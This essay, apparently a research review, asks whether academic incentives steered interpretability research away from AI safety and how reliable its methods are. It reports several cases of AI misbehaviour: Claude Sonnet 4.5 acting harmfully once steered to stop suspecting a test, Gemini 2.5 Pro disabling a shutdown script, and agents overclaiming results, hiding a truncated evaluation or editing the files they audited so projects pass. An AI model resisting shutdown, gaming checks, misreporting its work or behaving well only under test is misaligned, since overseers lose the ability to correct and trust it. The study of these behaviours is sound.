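A preference for small models doesn't show that publication incentives are responsible. Small models give anyone quicker answers, and OpenAI's interpretability researchers and ARC chose them without needing papers for a degree. Publication incentives may have more influence on what researchers do after the first result. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* acknowledges that its findings may not hold in much larger models. Checking this would take more work and computing power, and might produce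 only a less novel second paper, so a researcher who needs publications could reasonably start something new instead.

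## Did academic incentives draw research away from AI safety?

A researcher can explain a model well without making any AI system safer. Many of the people who built up mechanistic interpretability cared mainly about safety, and some of them now think the field has done too little for it. Whether academic rewards are to blame depends partly on what counts as safety research. Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it released in 2025, is a useful example that both company and university researchers cite.

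### When a model suspects a test

Before releasing a model, Anthropic puts it in invented situations that tempt it to do something harmful and counts how often it does. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, describes one set of 100 such prompts. In one, the model plays a company's AI assistant that has been passing the company's techniques to students. Emails mention a compliance scan that could expose this and a maintenance window during which the assistant could delete the files without leaving a record.

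Claude Sonnet 4.5 did nothing harmful on any of the 100 prompts, but in more than 80% of cases it wrote that the situation looked like a test. A model might behave well only because it suspects a test, so Anthropic could not conclude from the perfect score that it would behave as well outside tests.

Its researchers used steering to make the model less suspicious. They gave it two short texts, one about an AI undergoing testing and one about an AI having a conversation with a user, and recorded the activations at the last token of each. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first gave a vector v that roughly stands for "this is a test". Then, while the model worked through a prompt, they changed its activations x at every token to

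x − cv

where c is the strength of the steering. If c was too small nothing happened, and if it was too large the model produced nonsense, so they adjusted it by trial and error. They repeated the experiment with three more vectors made from pairs of texts, and with ten SAE features that had labels such as "Fantasy / fiction".

All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. Some also led to harmful actions, on at most 8–9% of the prompts. In the example above, the steered model deleted the files. Ten randomly chosen SAE features produced no harmful actions, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the result. Steering had less effect or none on two other tests.

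| Test | Answers that mentioned a test, before steering | Harmful actions before steering | Harmful actions after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting situations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one test of 14 vectors, misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions, rose from 0% to at most about 8%, and most of the vectors gave 5% or less. People often cite only the highest figure. Anthropic could not rule out that some vectors mix suspicion of being tested with ethics, in which case subtracting them would directly weaken the model's restraint. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier Anthropic model, acted harmfully on about 11% of the same 100 prompts without any steering. Anthropic concluded that the new model's good behaviour was partly real and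 partly depended on suspecting a test.

Even with these doubts, the experiment changed what the company could conclude from a safety test. University researchers could not have run it, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, but they can study substitutes. Tim Hua, at the research training programme MATS, worked on models that he and others had trained to act differently when tested. Researchers know what they put into a substitute, but a habit they trained in may not work like one that appeared by itself.

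### How much research reaches practical use?

In early 2023, safety researcher Stephen Casper did a quick check of every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2021 with "interpretability" in its title, and found four. In his judgement, none tested its method on anything of practical value, and one just called its explanations "obviously better" than the alternatives. He chose the papers this way to avoid picking easy targets, but four are too few to show how common the problem was, and most interpretability papers don't have the word in their titles. The conference also took place before mechanistic researchers arrived in large numbers, so at most the check suggests that academic interpretability already had a problem with usefulness.

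Casper also saw the problem in the safety community, citing an Anthropic paper that judged a technique by how easily people could form guesses about what neurons did. He wanted researchers to use their guesses for something. He and several colleagues planted 12 hidden triggers (trojans) in an image classifier and tested whether nine visualisation methods helped people pick the right trigger from a list. Even with the better methods, people chose correctly less than half the time on average. Finding a planted flaw is a reasonable stand-in for a safety problem, and it doesn't require access to a company's model.

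Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) did a much larger study, *From Insights to Actions*. They started from every paper at two language-processing conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, and followed citations in both directions to build a network of 185,384 papers. They also surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners. They studied "interpretability and analysis", which includes any work that aims at a deeper understanding of language systems.

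Interpretability papers were well cited, mostly by people outside the subfield. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from 2023 would have more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper from that year 57.1% of the time. But other papers mostly cited the influential ones as background. Of the 50 most-cited papers on other subjects, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper, according to automatic labels from the search engine Semantic Scholar. However, Mosbach and colleagues found 456 papers from outside the subfield that drew heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers, and over a third of these proposed new methods. For example, several techniques for reducing bias built on datasets that measure stereotypes.

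Orgad and colleagues cite this study as evidence that interpretability has had mainly conceptual influence. Two of them, Marius Mosbach and Mor Geva, also worked on the study itself, which reached a more positive conclusion. Both readings are defensible, because interpretability did not drive the most successful work in language processing but did help with a good deal of other work.

The study is weaker evidence about safety because it measures influence on language-processing research and leaves out effects on regulation or on users' trust. It also leaves out ICML, NeurIPS, ICLR and the forums, where most mechanistic work appeared. Survey respondents generally thought that progress in language processing would have been slower without interpretability, but still possible. Those who worked on interpretability rated its impact lower than those who didn't, which should worry enthusiasts. Interpretability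 researchers may know the field better, or they may be thinking of its average paper while outsiders remember the famous ones.

The most recent figure comes from a 2025 ICML workshop on actionable interpretability. Orgad and colleagues report that for 21.8% of submissions, at least one reviewer said the work was not actionable enough. The workshop had asked for actionable papers, so the rate might be higher at an ordinary conference. But its reviewers were looking for this fault, and one complaint was enough to count a paper. Papers that drew no complaint were not necessarily useful or related to safety.

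Casper, Mosbach's group and the workshop organisers all asked whether interpretability is useful. None of them compared university research with company research, or checked whether individual researchers changed topics once they needed to publish.

### Tying research to a task

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks and would work on specific problems that stand in the way of safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). The team was disappointed by the field's progress, including the team's own work on sparse autoencoders, and thought that newer models had given researchers more worthwhile things to study.

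The DeepMind team's method starts with a distant goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. Nobody can test a method on future models, so researchers choose a proxy task that they can attempt and measure now. For this goal, the task might be to find a current model that behaves differently when tested and suppress the difference. Success at a good proxy task would make researchers believe they were closer to the distant goal. Researchers may explore without a task at first, but the team suggests stopping after about two weeks to find one that can confirm what they think they have learned. It also tells them to try the simplest methods first.

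The team's study of a model that resisted being shut down shows how simple these methods can be. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that this apparent self-preservation came from confusion over two conflicting instructions. Once they told the model that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even then.

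This work did not require examining model activations. The DeepMind team acknowledges that its proposal is broader than mechanistic interpretability. Outsiders could do similar work on any model that shows its reasoning, so they can do some safety research without access to private weights.

The team also uses the Sonnet 4.5 experiment to argue for simple methods, because the best vector came from one pair of texts, despite years of work on SAEs. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the new strategy, Nanda said that the search for near-complete understanding had been useless for this problem. Anthropic's report is more favourable to SAEs. The SAEs showed which concepts had become more active in the tests as training went on. In a separate set of automated audits, an SAE feature labelled "Fake or suspicious content" was one of the two vectors that increased several kinds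 of bad behaviour.

The advice depends on the team's stated priorities. The team cares most about AGI going well and wants its work to pay off within about ten years. It thinks someone who mainly wants to understand neural networks should still test their explanations but has less need for a distant practical goal.

### Useful for what?

Orgad and colleagues agree with much of this but have a broader aim. They want the field to judge research by its actionability, which they rate on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies what someone should do, and validation is how well it shows that doing so helps. The IOI and ACDC papers score low on both scales, while Anthropic's audit of Claude scores high. They regard work like the IOI paper as necessary groundwork, but they want authors and reviewers to ask what each finding could be used for.

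Orgad and colleagues see safety as only one possible use of interpretability. Their other examples include helping doctors check a diagnosis, fixing a model's errors without retraining it, and designing better models. They cite the Mamba architecture as a success because its designers drew on the discovery of induction heads. Some safety researchers would count this as a harm. The same discovery had influenced an earlier architecture, H3, and that influence helped start the debate over whether to publish interpretability research at all. Orgad and colleagues know about this objection but still want to count better performance as a benefit.

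Conferences could therefore reward actionability without making research more relevant to safety. A student who wanted to satisfy such reviewers might well try to make a model faster or more accurate, because it is much easier to show that this worked than that a model has become less likely to deceive people.

### The defence of curiosity

Bau's talk in defence of curiosity was a reply to the DeepMind team. He divides his laboratory's research into three kinds. The first looks for gaps between a model's statements and its internal representations, as a lie detector would. The second tries to teach people things that AI systems have learned, such as new ideas in chess. The third investigates what thinking and meaning are, now that humans are no longer the only example. The first kind is closest to AI safety, but Bau considers the second the most important and thinks the field does too little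 of it.

Bau's main example is Galileo, who improved the spyglass and showed Venetian senators distant ships, for which they doubled his salary. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing of practical use to see, and found the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had a very good reason to look, because he had long been thinking about whether the Earth moves. Bau agreed and revised the text. The corrected story conflicts less with the position of the DeepMind team, which also allows curiosity if researchers start somewhere promising and test what they find.

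Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, made a stronger objection in a comment on the team's post. He thinks asking how a project will have an impact, and whether it will do so within ten years, steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. He worries that a project such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests could drift from making models safer to collecting evidence to persuade politicians.

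Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, replied that nearly all progress in the world comes from practical, step-by-step work. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven the AI development that created the danger. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some researchers should do it, but thinks too many already do, because they enjoy it.

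Famous discoveries are weak evidence here, since few people remember the curious scientists who found nothing. Ngo's comment is still relevant because he suspects that the culture of effective altruism, which emphasizes measurable impact, turned his generation of safety researchers away from ambitious science. If he is right, the pressure for quick and visible results came at least partly from the safety community.

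Basic research can also be defended on safety grounds alone. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao writes that future AI will probably differ a lot from current models, so a fix that nobody understands may stop working without warning. A scheming model's outputs may look the same as an honest model's, and researchers could tell the two apart only by understanding their internals. One reader added that developers who train against a simple warning signal may teach the model to hide that signal. On this view, a long study of a small circuit can be safety research even if it has no use for years. A count of "safety papers" would therefore depend heavily on whether the person counting agreed with Gao or with the DeepMind team.

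### Should interpretability and safety part ways?

Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who worked on AxBench, thinks interpretability researchers have tied their field too closely to safety. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) hopes interpretability will eventually help with safety but could not point to a case where it had. He gives the example of an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, interpretability played no part. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mostly on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and invest in interpretability for the long term.

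Potts wrote this in August 2025, shortly before Anthropic published its Sonnet 4.5 results. Those results answer part of his complaint, since interpretability researchers did help with a real safety test, though with a very simple tool. Potts wants the field to meet less scepticism and attract more of his "smartest colleagues", so he suggests deeper theory, more improvements to models and less concentration on safety. This is about the clearest case of someone recommending a move away from safety partly for the sake of the field's reputation, but his advice doesn't show that anyone changed topic for that reason.

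Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has nearly the opposite complaint. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) say safety researchers should rely less on mechanistic interpretability. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to take in, perhaps a paragraph, has to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

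Hendrycks and Hiscott also review the field's record. In one case, DeepMind researchers spent months studying Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found components that seemed to carry out a particular task. When the researchers changed the task's format slightly, the components explained the model's performance less well. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons at once and which Hendrycks helped develop.

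Their argument is strongest against the hope of explaining a whole model and weaker against partial explanations, since a safety team may need the answer to only one question. Their list of failures is also rather broad. It includes saliency maps, even though Chris Olah wanted to distinguish mechanistic interpretability from them. But the Sonnet 4.5 experiment a few months later fits their preference fairly well, because the researchers controlled a broad pattern in the activations instead of tracing a circuit.

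Hendrycks and Hiscott blame the field's direction on the enthusiasm of grantmakers and Anthropic's leaders, and on mathematically minded researchers' taste for tidy explanations, rather than on universities.

### Were academic incentives the cause?

Academic incentives drew research away from safety only if some researchers chose other topics because they needed papers. Many academics were not working on safety to begin with. Barez and colleagues trace the study of what neural networks can represent back to a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman followed the activations of a small network as it processed sentences word by word, and by 2015 researchers had found individual neurons that tracked quotation marks and line lengths. These researchers wanted to know how networks handle language and other tasks.

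Many researchers still value interpretability for reasons other than safety. When Mosbach and colleagues asked why interpretability matters, 90% of respondents chose understanding what models can and cannot do, 66% chose explaining models to users, and half chose making models more capable. Several added that understanding was valuable in itself. Most also thought interpretability very important for research on bias, which some people, but not all, would call a safety problem.

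When a small community that cares about safety joins a larger one with other interests, safety makes up a smaller share of the combined field even if nobody changes topic. A falling share of safety papers at conferences would therefore be poor evidence that reviewers had discouraged safety research.

The history of the company teams is also hard to explain by academic incentives. DeepMind's team spent years on general reverse engineering, and so did Anthropic's, which moved towards near-term safety work only over the past year, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Their members did not need papers to finish a degree or win a university job. They also had a safety reason for the older work. Nanda says many people had hoped to reverse-engineer a model thoroughly enough to be sure it contained no deception.

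Until recently, researchers also had less to work on. For years they had predicted that models would notice when they were being tested, but before 2025 they had seen only minor signs of it. A team that wanted to study this in 2022 would have had to imagine the behaviour or build a model that imitated it. This change in model behaviour, not publication incentives, explains why two company teams changed direction within about a year of each other.

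Incentives could still affect which safety problems academics study and how they study them. Among these critics, only Orgad and colleagues put much of the blame on publication standards. Their complaint is plausible for work like the shutdown study. A student who read a model's reasoning, found a confusing instruction and fixed it would have learned something useful about safety but would have no new technique to show reviewers, whereas training a new kind of SAE on the same model would give them one whether or not it helped. Yet the DeepMind team noticed the same preference for elaborate methods in itself and attributes it to intellectual satisfaction.

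To separate the two, someone could follow researchers who came to interpretability because of safety, and compare the topics chosen by those who joined universities and those who joined companies. Nobody seems to have done this. The comparison would also have to account for differences in access to models, and for the possibility that the people most determined to work on safety choose companies to begin with.

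## Did academic norms make the findings more reliable?

By 2018, university researchers had found that probes could extract linguistic information even from random representations, which contain nothing learned from text, because a powerful probe can learn many of the answers itself. Academics responded with controls, which are the best evidence that their norms make interpretability more reliable. But the same problem came back with newer methods, and people outside universities supplied some of the most useful checks.

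### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They also gave the probes a meaningless task, in which they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that it kept wherever it appeared. "Dog" might always count as an adverb, for example. Because the labels were random, a probe could get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

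| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-neuron probe has the best accuracy, but that accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo because the probe learned nonsense almost as well. Probes of this size were common at the time. Dropout, a technique for preventing overfitting, was also common, but it did not reliably make probes more selective.

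The control also affected the conclusion about which ELMo layer better represents parts of speech. Accuracy alone favored the first layer, where linear probes scored 97.2%, compared with 96.6% on the second, but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 compared with 26.0). Probes on the first layer may have done well partly because the word itself is easy to identify from that layer.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a probe's success on random labels comes only from the probe. One probe in the study scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Each label depends on the word, so activations that identify the word give the probe much of the information it needs to predict the label.

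Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to new problems. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers patch them in. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the paper's main layers did better than this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

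### SAEs on random networks

A 2018 paper by Julius Adebayo and others had shown that saliency maps could still look plausible after researchers randomised a model's weights. Seven years later, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried a similar test on sparse autoencoders. The group, from the University of Bristol, used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained SAEs on the activations of five versions:

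- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the original embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token at the input and output
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same word never looked the same twice

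They sampled 100 features from each SAE. For each feature, they gave a large language model texts that activated it, and the model wrote an explanation of the feature. They then gave the model texts with some tokens marked, and it used the explanation to predict whether those tokens were the ones that activated the feature. They counted the feature as interpretable if the predictions were accurate enough.

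In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar. This seems to be because a random network still treats the same word consistently. Features in the random versions tended to respond to one word or fragment, such as "small", "tasks" or "Fest", which made them very easy to explain. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the interpretability score did not reflect this difference.

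Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs learn something from trained models, though they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing. Anthropic had run a similar comparison in 2023 on one-layer models, and the scores did distinguish trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap between trained and random models in their smallest models, so the control that worked on a small model gave false reassurance about larger ones.

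Karvonen and colleagues included a partial reply in SAEBench. They trained SAEs on one layer of a billion-parameter Pythia model before training, when its weights were random, and after. On most metrics that use labelled concepts, the SAEs from the trained model did much better, especially at sparse probing (detecting a concept with a few entries) and spurious correlation removal. The SAEs from the random model did better on targeted probe perturbation. Chanin's later audit recommended dropping spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, so the sparse probing result is more trustworthy. The sparse probing comparison is still imperfect because ordinary probes also do worse on random models. But it suggests that looking for specific concepts can reveal a difference between trained and random models that doesn't show up when researchers check whether features are easy to describe.

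In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. One version fixed the dictionary's directions at random values, another fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active at random values, and a third let the directions move only a limited distance from random starting points. These SAEs did nearly as well as fully trained ones.

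| Measure | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing a model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The version with movable directions is only partly random. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Within that limit, a direction that starts out unrelated to a real feature can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with it.

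Korznikov and colleagues' other experiment avoids this problem. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and checked how many the SAEs recovered. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them found only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, found 43%. A researcher who saw only the reconstruction score could not have known that most of the features were missing.

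### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. The scanner measures so many places that some will seem to respond by chance unless the analysis corrects for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs a similar correction. Its basic proposal is to repeat the whole analysis on many random networks with the same architecture and calculate

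p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this to BERT, a language model from 2018, using probes that detect whether a film review is positive. The probes did clearly better than guessing on every layer, but no layer did significantly better than 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did.

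Another test used probes that predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so the trained layers seem to build up some geographic information. Comparing the probe only with guessing would have attributed to the layers information that was already in the embeddings. However, a layer that fails the test may still contain the information if it simply passed it along.

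The paper's larger argument is that an explanation is a statistical estimate. Researchers infer it from limited data, so they should report how uncertain it is, as a medical trial would. To make this precise, they have to choose a set of questions about the network, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. A question might be "what will the model output if this head is deleted?" The error of an explanation e is then

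L(e) = average of D(N(q), e(q)) over the questions q

where N(q) is the network's real answer and e(q) is the answer the explanation predicts. Researchers should report the error of their best explanation, how much the explanation changes with new data, and which alternatives they have ruled out.

One objection is that better methods will solve these problems without a general theory. The paper argues in response that many of the improvements so far, such as limiting the power of probes, are statistical remedies that people introduced one at a time. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce ideas, not test them.

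It also says the tests can require little computation, which is true for probes. SAEs require more, because each random network needs its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor for each SAE, so 20 would take ten days. A laboratory can manage that, but it is a significant delay for a student with a deadline.

### When several explanations fit

More data will not help a researcher choose between two explanations that fit the network equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A network receives X, which is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the network outputs 1 if either is 1. Suppose a researcher tests circuits by setting everything outside them to 0. The output is always right with A alone, B alone, or both. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B.

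Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Here a different intervention solves it. If the researcher sets A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1. This rules out the explanation that uses only B, under which the output would be 0. The same test on B rules out the explanation that uses only A, which leaves the correct one. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidate explanations.

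Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found multiple explanations that fit equally well in trained networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many different parts of the network could compute XOR perfectly on their own, and each part allowed several interpretations. The researchers also looked for two different algorithms in the network and found perfect matches for both, even under a test that changes intermediate values and checks that the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

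Networks this small could be unusual, but larger models also have backup components. In the IOI study, when Wang and colleagues deleted the name mover heads, other heads took over. Whether this redundancy matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. But if two mechanisms can each produce a dangerous behaviour, someone who finds and deletes only one of them will not remove the behaviour.

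### Do circuits and features stay the same?

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much circuits change when a researcher repeats the search. It used edge attribution patching and its variants on three standard tasks, including IOI, in GPT-2 small and two versions of a billion-parameter Llama model. It compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

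| What changed | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| A random resample of the same examples | 0.561 |
| A new set of examples | 0.790 |
| Reworded prompts | 0.799 |

For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.561 means they share about 72% of their connections, and 0.79 means about 88%. The paper tentatively suggests a minimum of 0.8 under resampling for calling a circuit stable, and the average here is well below that.

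Changing the search settings had a larger effect. In one Llama model, some settings produced circuits whose index against the most typical circuit was only 0.07 to 0.09. These are the paper's most striking figures, but they should be interpreted with caution. On IOI, every circuit from that model gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so the researchers were comparing circuits that did not work. On another task, one circuit had 10 connections and the most typical one had 28, which limits the index to 0.36 even if all 10 match.

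Méloux and colleagues also say that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, since some of it comes from noise that better methods could remove. Other researchers have had some success in reducing this noise. *Certified Circuits* (2026) keeps a component only if it is selected consistently when parts of the data are deleted. Across 40 runs with different random seeds on an image model, the average overlap was 0.973. The overlap is high partly because the method leaves out borderline components, and changing the seed is a milder test than changing the settings. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* suggests that some of the variation is real, because differently worded templates for the same task activate different circuits.

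Stability is also an imperfect standard, because a researcher who selected only for it could end up with a circuit that explains nothing specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples, but largely because circuits for different tasks contained the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of single neurons were task-specific but inconsistent.

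SAE features also vary between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature with its closest partner in the other SAE and counted it as shared if the two were similar enough. SAEs trained on a small Pythia model shared 42% of their features, while SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even when they compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

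Earlier results were more reassuring. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds, and Paulo and Belrose cite previous findings that SAEs on GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their features. The difference comes partly from dictionary size and partly from design. Older SAEs, which penalise the total size of the coefficients, were more stable than the newer TopK design even at the same sparsity. TopK was one of the most successful designs in 2024, when researchers were competing to improve reconstruction, so that competition may have made features less reproducible without anyone noticing.

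The 30% figure probably makes the problem look worse than it is. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found that stable features account for most of an SAE's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. As a group, they tend to occupy the same region of activation space in every run, so two SAEs can divide up the same information differently. This is reassuring for reconstructing activations, but it counts against the idea that each dictionary entry is a real unit of the model's thinking.

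### Checking published results

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has had more scrutiny than most, and it has partly held up. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang and Geng, 2026) tested the original hand-traced circuit and several automated ones. The circuits matched the full model's answer 97.3–99.5% of the time when the model was right, but only 11.4–41.7% of the time when it was wrong. Restoring some of the missing attention heads raised one circuit's match rate on wrong answers from 14.2% to 75.1%, with almost no loss on correct ones. The original circuit therefore explains the model's correct answers much better than its mistakes, and an average over all prompts can hide this if the model is usually right.

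Faithfulness scores also depend heavily on apparently minor choices about how to remove the rest of the model, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that the worse of two circuits of the same size can get the higher faithfulness score, because removing everything else changes the conditions in which the circuit normally operates.

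*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same behaviour. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues say that many useful replications, criticisms and negative results never become papers and are scattered across forums, Discord servers and private messages. They want a shared platform where people can add such checks to a study at any time.

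AI agents can now do some of the checking. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a project's report, runs its code and tries to reproduce its results. They tested it on 30 interpretability projects, and more than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. The agents caught 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers found, and 51 more that the humans missed.

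AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 projects, so this is not a failure rate for published papers. The standard was also strict, because a project failed a check if it failed in any of three runs. Many failures were due to missing packages or incompatible software. One of the ten human projects was the study of belief tracking by Prakash and colleagues. The agents that checked it found that one notebook would not open because some closing brackets were missing, which is no reason to doubt the findings. In another human project, on erasing knowledge from models, the code for two reported experiments was missing, so nobody could rerun them from the material provided.

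The projects by AI agents had more worrying faults. One agent, asked to replicate the IOI study, concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, even though its circuit had kept −4.2% of the model's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the famous result. In another project, an agent calculated a score from only the first 20 examples and didn't disclose this. In early runs, the auditing agents also sometimes edited the files they were checking so that a project would pass.

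### Who supplied the rigour?

Many of these checks came from universities. Hewitt and Liang were at Stanford, Heap's group was at Bristol, and Bai's was mostly at Chicago. A group at Grenoble did the work on non-identifiability and unstable circuits, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges the same Grenoble funding, so these papers are not independent of one another. Other checks came from outside universities. Miller worked at the safety organisation FAR AI, his two co-authors were independent researchers, and Paulo and Belrose were at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.

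Causal scrubbing, one of the most demanding tests of a circuit, also came from outside academia. Redwood Research published it on the Alignment Forum in 2022. It requires a researcher to state exactly what information each part of a model uses. In the explanation of "ABABA", for instance, the induction head attends to positions based only on the token just before each one. If this is right, a researcher can replace the earlier head's output at a position that follows an A with its output at a position that follows an A in an unrelated text, without changing anything important. Causal scrubbing simultaneously makes every replacement that the explanation allows.

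Redwood's test would catch the mistake in the example with A and B. If only A mattered, replacing B with its value from a random input would not change the output. But if 0 and 1 are equally likely, then a quarter of the time X will be 0 and the replacement for B will be 1, and the network will wrongly output 1. Redwood's researchers had a test for this kind of error more than two years before the Grenoble papers named the general problem in interpretability. Passing the test doesn't prove that an explanation is the only one possible, a point the Grenoble group added.

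The two communities also depend on each other's tools. Heap and colleagues could test an untrained Pythia model because EleutherAI had released one, and they built on EleutherAI's open-source code for training SAEs and scoring explanations. Méloux and colleagues ran their experiments with an existing library for attribution patching. Miller and colleagues released their own library. Such tools make controls easier to run, but researchers can still skip them. *CircuitKIT* lets researchers compare circuits with matched baselines, yet most of its demonstrations use a single random seed.

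Peer review has been an unreliable safeguard. Reviewers accepted probing papers before control tasks existed, and later accepted circuit papers that gave no estimate of uncertainty. Méloux and colleagues say this omission is still normal. Nobody seems to have counted how many accepted papers include a random-network control, or whether the share rose after 2023. Without that count, it is hard to tell whether conferences made the typical paper more careful or only gave critics a place to publish.

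Publication incentives could easily produce the second result. The first paper to show that a popular method fails on random networks is new and surprising, and ICML accepted the Grenoble study of unstable circuits. Researchers who run the same control on their own method get much less credit, and may be unable to publish if the method fails. Reviewers rarely have time to check. In Bai and colleagues' study, people took an average of 2.2 hours to evaluate a project, and often more than three hours when humans had written it.

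Automated audits could make this check routine. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a conference that used AI agents to test papers' code and decide whether authors needed to explain or repair something. The agents had 30 minutes for each audit. In one case, they skipped the full experiment after reading the authors' estimate of how long it would take.

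## What did researchers do when they did not need academic publications?

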